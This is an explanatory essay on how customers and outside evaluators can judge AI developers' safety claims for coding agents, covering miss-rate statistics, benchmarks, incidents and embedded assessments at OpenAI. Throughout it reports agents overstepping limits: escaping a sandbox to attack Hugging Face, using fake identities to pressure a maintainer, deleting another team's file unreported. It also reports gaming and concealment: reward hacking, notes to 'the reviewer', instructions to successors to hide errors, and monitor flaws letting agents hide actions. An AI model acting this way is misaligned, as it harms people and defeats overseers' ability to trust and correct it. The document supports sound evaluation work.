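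This uncertainty protects developers with bad results. Suppose that in the example each developer has only a 50% chance of having tested its safeguard, and that buyers can't tell which ones have. A silent developer may then have a bad result or no result, so buyers expect it to have a miss rate of about 39%. The developer with 40% no longer gains by publishing, and buyers assume the one with 80% has about half its actual miss rate. A developer that expects a bad result also has less reason to run the test.

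Publishing also risks misuse and leaks into training. A developer with good results may decide that these risks outweigh the benefit, so some developers that don't publish have nothing to hide.

The assumption that fails most seriously is verification. The economists' model assumes that a seller can either prove its quality or say nothing, but a developer can also choose which true number to publish. Anthropic's own tests of auto mode gave miss rates from about 6% to 17%, depending on the actions tested, and the independent test gave 81%. A company that ran several such tests could publish only the most flattering result without stating anything false. Customers may also disagree about which product is better, since one with fewer misses may have more false alarms.

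When readers don't know whether a developer ran a test, the lack of a published result is only weak evidence that the result was bad. It is stronger evidence when the developer has published the same measurement for earlier models or has promised to publish it. Anthropic has said that its system cards will include Siren results, so a future card without them would give readers good reason to suspect the rates had risen. The same reasoning applies to details missing from a published claim. A developer always knows how many attempts its test allowed and which safeguards were on, so if it reports a low rate without these details, readers should assume the test was easy to pass.

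## Judging a safety claim from outside, step by step

A company choosing a coding agent often has only the developer's published figure and what it can find out itself. Suppose a developer advertises that its agent "blocks 99% of unauthorised actions" and adds only that it tested 500 of them. This claim is invented, but a customer can examine a real one in the same way.

### Restate the claim so that it could be false

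The slogan could mean that the safeguards stop 99% of the unauthorised actions the agent attempts, or that 99% of tasks end without one. If the agent without safeguards would take an unauthorised action in only 1% of tasks, the second claim would be true even if the safeguards blocked nothing.

The customer needs to know how many unauthorised actions would take effect in its own work. A more useful version of the claim is that, with the current release on default settings, at most 1% of the unauthorised actions the agent attempts in ordinary coding work take effect. Evidence can contradict this version. If 5 of 100 attempts took effect, it would very probably be false, because a true rate of 1% would produce 5 or more in only about one sample in 300.

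The customer should also ask for the false alarm rate, because a safeguard that blocked every action would satisfy this version of the claim too. If the developer objects that it never meant to claim so much, the customer has at least learned what the 99% figure doesn't cover.

### List what is missing and bound the answer

This developer has disclosed only the sample size, which is one of eight items a reader needs to compare two rates. The customer doesn't know, for instance, what counted as unauthorised, where the 500 actions came from, which safeguards were on or who judged the results.

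Some gaps matter more than others. Chance adds little uncertainty, since 5 misses in 500 actions are compatible with a true miss rate of 0.4% to 2.3%. The choice of actions could matter far more. If a share s of the customer's unauthorised actions differ from those the developer tested, and the safeguards miss a share m of these, then

overall miss rate = (1 − s) × 1% + s × m

The customer doesn't know s or m, but can roughly estimate m from results for a similar product. Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's own test, and 70% of the overreaching actions its classifier reviewed in the independent test.

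| Assumptions | s | m | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0% | any | 1% |
| Intermediate | 20% | 17% | 4.2% |
| Unfavourable | 50% | 70% | 35.5% |

If the customer's agents attempt 100 unauthorised actions a month, between 1 and about 36 would take effect. On a disposable test project, even 36 may be acceptable, so the customer needn't investigate further. If a single unauthorised action could destroy a production database, even 1 a month is too many, and the customer should cut off the agents' access to the database whatever the true rate is. Further investigation is worthwhile when the decision depends on where in this range the rate lies.

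### Allow for tests that the developer didn't publish

Suppose the customer initially considers the safeguard equally likely to work or to fail. Working safeguards pass a certain test 90% of the time, and failing ones pass it 30% of the time. If the developer announces the test in advance, runs it once and reports a pass, the chance that the safeguard works becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

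Now suppose the developer runs five such tests without telling anyone and publishes one pass. A working safeguard almost always passes at least one of the five, but a failing one also does so with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance that the safeguard works is then only

(0.5 × 1.00) / (0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.83) ≈ 55%

The full set of results would have been much more informative.

| Tests passed, out of five | Chance that the safeguard works |
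|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

In every one of these cases, the customer would see the same single pass.

The 55% assumes that the five results are independent. If the tests share a weakness, they tend to pass or fail together, and the developer has less to choose from. If the results always agree, choosing among them makes no difference and the figure stays at 75%. Customers seldom know whether a developer picked the published result from several. If the developer is equally likely to have run one test or five, a published pass raises the chance to about 63%.

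A customer can therefore give more weight to a test that the developer announced in advance, or to one it reports for every model, as Anthropic has promised to do with Siren. The hypothetical developer offers neither, so its 99% figure should change the customer's opinion only slightly.

### Look for independent results

iAfrica notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to try to change this. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

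Some of the benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards resist attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Others cover cheating by agents, prompt injection, flattery of users, manipulative "dark patterns", data protection, excessive use of tokens and ideological bias. Coverage varies by model, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only eight for Gemini 4 Neon.

The benchmarks on reward hacking and prompt injection are the most relevant to unwanted actions. Reward hacking here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

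| Benchmark | Among the lowest rates | Among the highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, share of runs | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, success within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results on reward hacking, but Google's models were the best on prompt injection, with Anthropic's close behind. Open-weight models from Nvidia and Moonshot ranked near the bottom on both. A developer's name is also a poor guide to a particular model's behavior, because Google's reward-hacking rates ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

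The two benchmarks also use different scales. If attacks succeed independently, a 2.3% success rate within 15 attacks is about 0.16% per attack. A customer therefore can't conclude that an agent that scores 2.3% on prompt injection is less safe than one that scores 0.8% on reward hacking.

Astra's 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which would make 125 runs if each scenario had one variant. There were probably more, because 125 runs can produce only multiples of 0.8%, and Sol's rate was 1.1%. Astra's 0.8% would be compatible with a true rate of 0.1% to 4.4% if it came from one cheating run in 125, and with 0.3% to 2.0% if it came from four in 500.

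These ranges treat all runs as independent, although runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. The cheating rates in the 25 scenarios average 0.8%, so they add up to about 20 percentage points, and Astra cheated in at most about a fifth of the runs of any one scenario. But with only 25 scenarios, even if they were a random sample of such situations, Astra could still cheat most of the time in up to about 11% of the situations Gray Swan didn't test.

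An average can also hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% could come almost entirely from one scenario in which it cheated every time, and it would then badly mislead a customer whose work resembled that scenario. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much firmer evidence, because a rate of 62.8% requires cheating in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, but it does business with companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers evaluations they can cite in their model cards. The company created 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, and its December 2 changelog mentions a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

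These ties matter because outsiders can't fully check the results. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but Fakti quotes Gray Swan's Nick Winter as wanting evidence that people can verify and challenge. Another tester could check the scoring if Gray Swan shared the items in confidence. The ties don't prove bias, and Nvidia's Nemotron did very badly on prompt injection.

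Customers can also compare the tracker with other tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, Gemini at 75% and Grok at 78%. Opus 5.5 did much better than Grok on both tests, but the results may differ for OpenAI. Because Muse Spark had the second-lowest rate, any OpenAI model on CheatBench must have cheated at least 39% of the time, though it may not have been one of the versions that led Gray Swan's ranking.

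Such results help the customer estimate how often the model behind the invented product will attempt to misbehave. They don't measure what share of those attempts the product's safeguards stop, so the 99% claim still needs a separate test.

### Run a small test

The customer can test the product on a disposable copy of a project, with fake credentials and nothing valuable within the agent's reach. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a useful example. It gives agents programming problems on which they can easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. It looks for cheating with unit tests hidden from the agent, a model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little. A customer could therefore start with a judge and a check for edited test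 files, and have a person read the unclear runs.

The tasks should also put the agent under pressure. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a benchmark in which the safe approach keeps failing while a harmful shortcut works. On average, models chose the harmful option 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% with it. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2% to 10.5% under maximum pressure, and to 40.3% when the harmful tool also had an innocent-sounding name. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but a customer who uses only easy tasks with clearly labelled dangers could still overestimate an agent's safety.

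A small test can refute the 99% claim much more easily than it can confirm it. By the rule of three, confirming it takes about 300 unauthorised attempts without a miss. If the safeguard misses 35% of attempts, a test with ten attempts has a 91% chance of producing at least two misses. A safeguard that missed 1% would produce that many in only about one such test in 230. These figures count unauthorised attempts rather than tasks, so if the agent oversteps in one task in ten, the customer needs about 100 tasks to get ten attempts.

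Suppose the customer defines a miss in advance and runs 200 tasks. The agent attempts 20 unauthorised actions, and three of them take effect, all after vague messages such as "tidy this up". In 200 matching tasks where the user authorises the action, the safeguards block six.

Three misses in 20 is 15%, which is consistent with a true rate of 5% to 36%. If the true rate were 1%, three or more misses would occur in only about one in 1,000 such tests, so the claim is very probably false on tasks like these. The developer could fairly reply that the customer wrote the tasks to tempt the agent, and that they don't represent ordinary work. The customer must also report every round of testing, because reporting only the worst round is as misleading as reporting only the best.

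### What access to the model cannot show

An outsider can run a model as often as they like and still learn little about how the developer trained it. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Nobody could have worked out that figure by using Claude. An outsider also can't tell whether an agent does well on a test because it is generally careful or because its training included similar tasks.

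Internal versions of a model may behave differently from the released one. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks with no mention of one. Developers also use unreleased models for their own work and research, so a misbehaving agent can do damage before any customer has access to it.

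An outsider also can't test safeguards that the developer hasn't released, or see how much each released one contributes. Anthropic's generally available models come with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity, while some evaluators and partners receive versions with these safeguards reduced. A customer who sees the public product stop an attack may not know whether the model would have stopped without the classifier. A developer can also change a hosted product after the test, so the customer should record the date and version with the result. Evaluators with access inside the company can investigate some of these questions.

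### Check the record of incidents

Incidents can reveal failures that no test was designed to find. But the three best-known incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, with some of the usual safeguards missing.

| Case | Safeguards off, missing or defeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Sandbox on but defeated; state of the model's cyber filters unconfirmed | Agents broke into a real company's systems |
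| Anthropic's review of its test runs | Product classifiers and monitoring absent; internet connected by mistake | Six runs out of 141,006 led to three incidents |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Developers' cyber filters off; internet on by design; no purpose-built live monitoring | 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs |

In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Unlike the other two cases, this one shows a barrier failing while it was on, so it is a good reason to doubt any developer who calls a sandbox escape-proof. It doesn't show how often agents escape from deployed products, because OpenAI was testing the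 agents' hacking skills, which few customers ask a coding agent to use.

The attack also shows how slowly a developer may discover an incident. According to the law firm Lowenstein, OpenAI took about a week after the escape to realise that its own test was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

That disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. The six affected runs are about one in 23,500. This isn't the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can, because the total covers every run in which the model could have obtained internet access, including those in which it never did. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, and the count leaves out the fourth incident, which Anthropic missed in its search.

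The prompts in these runs told the models that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. In one incident, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. In the other two, the models carried on. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released products would have blocked the harmful actions. If so, the incidents show what Claude may do in a misconfigured environment without those safeguards, but little about the risk to customers. But the claim is Anthropic's own judgement, and it would be more convincing if the company published a replay of the runs with the safeguards on.

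The UK AI Security Institute gave seven models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters to see the most the models could do. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions outside the test's scope and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

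All of Sol's actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine affected runs. If the institute divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 overstepped in about half of its runs. A model with no violations in 17 runs could still have a true violation rate of up to about 16%, so the test doesn't rule out that the other five models sometimes overstep too.

Experts interpret these cases differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that a system asked to hack will hack, and that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that agents from several developers repeatedly took unauthorised routes when they seemed useful, even though the companies had strong incentives to prevent this. The UK test gives Hobbhahn some support, because in some runs the agents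 overstepped even though they could have completed the task as intended. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to apply the rates to ordinary products, whose users rarely ask for an attack.

Nobody can calculate a safeguard's miss rate from runs in which it was off. For the invented claim, the Anthropic and UK cases show only that an agent may attempt serious unauthorised actions, so the safeguards have something to block. Of the three cases, only the Hugging Face attack shows a safeguard failing to block something, and that safeguard was a different company's sandbox.

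The customer should also look for incidents involving the product itself. *Reward Hacking in the Wild* collects public complaints about AI agents, and its page *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 of them, including 622 about destructive actions and 45 about tampering with tests. The site classes 121 complaints as severe. The customer can use such complaints to find tasks for its own test. But a model sorted them, and nobody has verified the events. There is also no count of how often people used the agents without trouble, so a popular product could collect more complaints than a dangerous one with few users.

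Finding no incidents is weak evidence of safety, because developers don't have to report every incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to state officials, even the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

### State a conclusion and how certain it is

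The customer can now give a separate answer, with its own level of confidence, to each part of the claim:

| Conclusion | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards miss more than 1% of unauthorised actions when the user's message is vague | High, above 95% | Three misses in 20 attempts |
| They stop most unauthorised actions in ordinary work | Moderate, about 80% | They stopped 17 of 20 on tempting tasks, and even the unfavourable estimate is about 65% |
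| They stop 99% in ordinary work | Low, perhaps 10% | The developer chose the evidence and hasn't described it |

The percentages are judgements, and another careful reader might choose somewhat different ones. Writing them down still helps the customer work out which new evidence would change its decision. If the developer showed that its 500 actions were a random sample from real customers' work, and that it had run no other tests, the 10% should rise considerably. Three misses in another ten attempts would lower the 10% further.

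On this evidence, the customer could reasonably use the agent on projects with good backups, tell its programmers to name the branches they want deleted, and give the agent no access to production data.

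## Relying on evaluators who have been given access

The customer in the previous section doubted the 99% claim mainly because the developer had chosen the evidence and hadn't described it. An evaluator with access to the developer's records could find out how the developer picked its 500 actions and how many other tests it ran. The customer would then have to judge the evaluator's report, which depends on what the evaluator saw and what it was free to publish.

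In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. GovAI recommends that these assessments start with how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models act as their developers intend.

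### What each kind of access can test

| Access | What an evaluator can examine | A claim this can test |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product's behaviour on tasks the evaluator chooses | The agent seldom deletes a branch without permission |
| Model internals | The full reasoning, and the activity inside the model as it works | The agent doesn't behave well merely because it recognises a test |
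| Training data and records | Tasks, transcripts, rewards and copies of the model saved during training | Training did not reward altering the tests |
| Logs of internal use | What the developer's own agents did and what its monitors flagged | The developer's agents have not evaded its monitors |
| Staff | How people chose tests, read the results and responded to warnings | The developer follows its own safety procedures |

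A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass any number of tests run through the public interface. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's inner workings. With that access, they can look for signs that the model recognises a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention one.

Training records show how a tendency developed. In an article on training-run assessments, Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share, and that evaluators should also examine saved copies of the model, training tasks, transcripts, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. If a coding agent altered tests halfway through training and then apparently stopped, these records could show whether it was still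 cheating without mentioning it. An evaluator could also inspect 100 random inputs to the reward, as Redwood Research suggests, to see whether the grader was reading the model's reasoning.

A developer's staff can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. An outsider who received only the transcripts that Anthropic searched for break-ins would have had no reason to suspect that the company had missed others.

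### Testing four claims about subversion

Apollo Research has agreed to assess four claims at OpenAI, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

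Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion as a model undermining the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to itself or its successors. An agent would be attempting subversion if it altered the monitor that reads its transcripts, but cheating if it altered a programmer's tests.

To test the claim about training, Apollo can look for runs in which the model attempted subversion and check whether those runs earned more reward than others. It can then question copies of the model from before and after those runs to see whether the tendency grew. OpenAI will provide code, datasets, rewards and the available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has already reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour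 from users.

The claim that no stage of training rewarded subversion is much harder to confirm than to refute, since a single such stage would refute it. If one transcript in 100,000 contained rewarded subversion, an evaluator who read 3,000 at random would have only a 3% chance of seeing an example. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 transcripts, so the evaluator has to use other models to search them, and those models make mistakes.

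Apollo could test the claim about provoking subversion on released models without access to OpenAI. With access, it can also test unreleased models and earlier copies, and use OpenAI's tools and computing power. But the model may recognize that it is being tested, a problem Apollo also found in its previous work with OpenAI. A test that finds no problem is much more convincing if Apollo shows that the model mistook it for real work.

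The claim about internal use depends on how well the monitors work. Suppose they have flagged no attempts at subversion and catch each attempt independently with the same probability.

| Share of attempts that monitors catch | Attempts that could still have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |

These are the largest numbers of attempts that would have more than a 5% chance of all going unnoticed. To estimate the share of attempts that the monitors catch, an evaluator can stage some. If the monitors catch 90 of 100, the true rate for such attempts is probably between 83% and 94%. But real attempts may be subtler than staged ones, so the evaluator should also read a sample of transcripts that the monitors passed.

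California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Readers will be able to compare this claim with Apollo's findings on internal use. The state has not proved the claim in court, and many of the incidents may not count as subversion under Apollo's definition. But if Apollo reports no attempts at subversion during the same period, it should explain how it classified those incidents.

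### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They include Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Organisation | Subject | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
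| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its monitors missed | Saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good and cover enough | Selected tests, a large number of past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The activity inside OpenAI's models |

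Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and the two organisations intend to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to a second METR assessment, which would examine its monitors.

Goodfire's work is different because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but an outsider should give them about the same weight as OpenAI's own research.

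OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

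Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, so a reader may see a conclusion without its support. It cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

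### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce states that its access is not comparable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

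If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could find cases where that part of training rewarded subversion, but it couldn't conclude that OpenAI's training in general doesn't reward it. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, have warned that the limits may prevent a definitive result.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, also objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked, but a preselected list of employees may leave out those with the most critical views.

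Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. The three aren't neutral, because they have a dispute with the company, but Transluce's statement supports them on this point. OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz points out that the firings could make the remaining staff more reluctant to talk to evaluators, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

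He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures and commitments. This gap is serious because few questions are harder for outsiders to answer on their own.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, says the evaluators get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing the key safety claims. The company also says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

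The industry may have no agreed standard, but OpenAI had several published proposals to draw on. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared on 18 September. It calls for access equivalent to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. METR published its own proposal in October, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's current assignment is narrower than this proposal. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

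Developers have a reason to restrict access, since an evaluator might take confidential information to a rival. But OpenAI could reduce that risk by requiring evaluators to use OpenAI's devices on its premises, as it did in an earlier pilot. This precaution protects files however many training runs an evaluator sees, so it addresses the risk better than narrowing the evaluation's scope.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The assessments can still be useful, because METR doesn't need access to Slack to find misbehaviour in the transcripts of a training run. The lack of access matters more for the claim about internal use, because METR might learn from employees' conversations about an incident that the monitors missed.

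Anthropic was the first to pledge employee-level access, and Altman made his promise in response. The forum's letter also links to statements on embedding evaluators by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Outsiders can judge OpenAI's pledge, largely because Apollo and Transluce published the restrictions they had accepted, but they can't judge the others until the companies publish their terms.

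### What finished assessments left out

Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, always with an escort. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and another could have let Codex agents act with all of their user's permissions.

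A customer testing the public product could not have found the flaw in the internal monitoring, so the pilot is good evidence that access is valuable. It is weaker evidence of how safe the system is now. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. They also assessed the system as it was on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

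OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers can rely on the summary's descriptions of flaws, because removing other material doesn't make those flaws less real. But they can't infer from the summary that the researchers found no others.

A related problem is that some omissions in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 are unmarked. METR had adopted AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, and the forum's letter cites the report as an early example. Evaluators can therefore disclose the terms of their access and still leave readers unable to tell where material is missing. Marking each omission with a short reason, such as "security detail removed", would usually be enough and reveal nothing sensitive.

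Time also limits what an evaluator can find, because even complete records are of limited use if nobody has time to read them or to check the work of AI agents that do. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, spread over three visits, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

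A developer can also give outsiders its safety case instead of its records. Reviewers can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate. For example, a developer might argue that its coding agent is safe because a monitor catches 95% of unauthorised deletions. A reviewer can see that the argument fails if the agent knows when the monitor is off. To check the 95%, the reviewer needs the test runs or a chance to repeat them. Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming in April 2026, but they too could not check everything. Readers of such a review should distinguish the steps the reviewers tested from those they took on trust.

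### Questions to put to a report

Five questions help a reader judge how independent an assessment was. The table compares the conditions in the forum's letter with the terms that Transluce accepted.

| Question | Forum's condition | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | No payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the developer | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
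| Who chose the scope? | Access like that of highly privileged employees | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| Who could block publication? | Evaluator has full editorial control, apart from time-limited redactions for listed reasons | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| What did the developer refuse? | Evaluator discloses the nature of its access | Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined |
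| Do redactions affect the conclusion? | Developer allows the release of findings and evidence | Transluce can say publicly if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce's terms are strong on payment and on disclosing refusals, but weakest on redactions. The forum would permit redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI can request the removal of any "non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. How much Transluce can publish therefore depends largely on how OpenAI uses this right, though Transluce can take disagreements to the board committee.

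The letter also calls for several evaluators with different expertise, and for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and lost funding. An evaluator that expects to be invited back may soften its findings even without pressure from the developer. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, which want more access, so they have a stake in what the letter requests. But most signatories work elsewhere, and the letter's conditions are also in readers' interest.

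The right to report refusals matters because readers otherwise can't tell whether a silent developer has a bad result or no result. If Transluce reports that OpenAI had a particular test result and declined to share it, readers know that OpenAI ran the test, and OpenAI can't benefit from doubt about that. It may still have had a good reason to refuse.

A reader also needs the technical details of the assessment. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's own principles for outside assessors include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. A delay can prevent attackers from using a flaw before it is fixed, but it should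 have a deadline, or the developer could postpone publication indefinitely.

The answers to these questions affect how reassuring a clean report should be. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious fault, and that evaluators never report a fault that isn't there. An evaluator with narrow access would find a real fault 20% of the time, and one with wide access 80% of the time. After a clean report from the evaluator with wide access, the chance of a fault is

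(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

| Evaluator's position | Chance that a real fault appears in the report | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access, free to publish | 20% | 44% |
| Wide access, but the developer removes half of the faults without a trace | 40% | 38% |
| Wide access, free to publish | 80% | 17% |

The percentages are invented, but they show that secret redactions can cancel most of the benefit of wide access, and why a clean report from a narrow assessment should hardly change a reader's mind. A reported fault is convincing in all three cases.

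In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed grading this kind of confidence with four AI assurance levels, which run from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots are much closer to the lower end, because they cover agreed subjects for limited periods and OpenAI controls much of what the evaluators see. That may satisfy a customer choosing a coding agent, but it should not satisfy a government that wants to know whether a developer is concealing a dangerous model. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would move developers up the scale and keep findings from going out of date so quickly.

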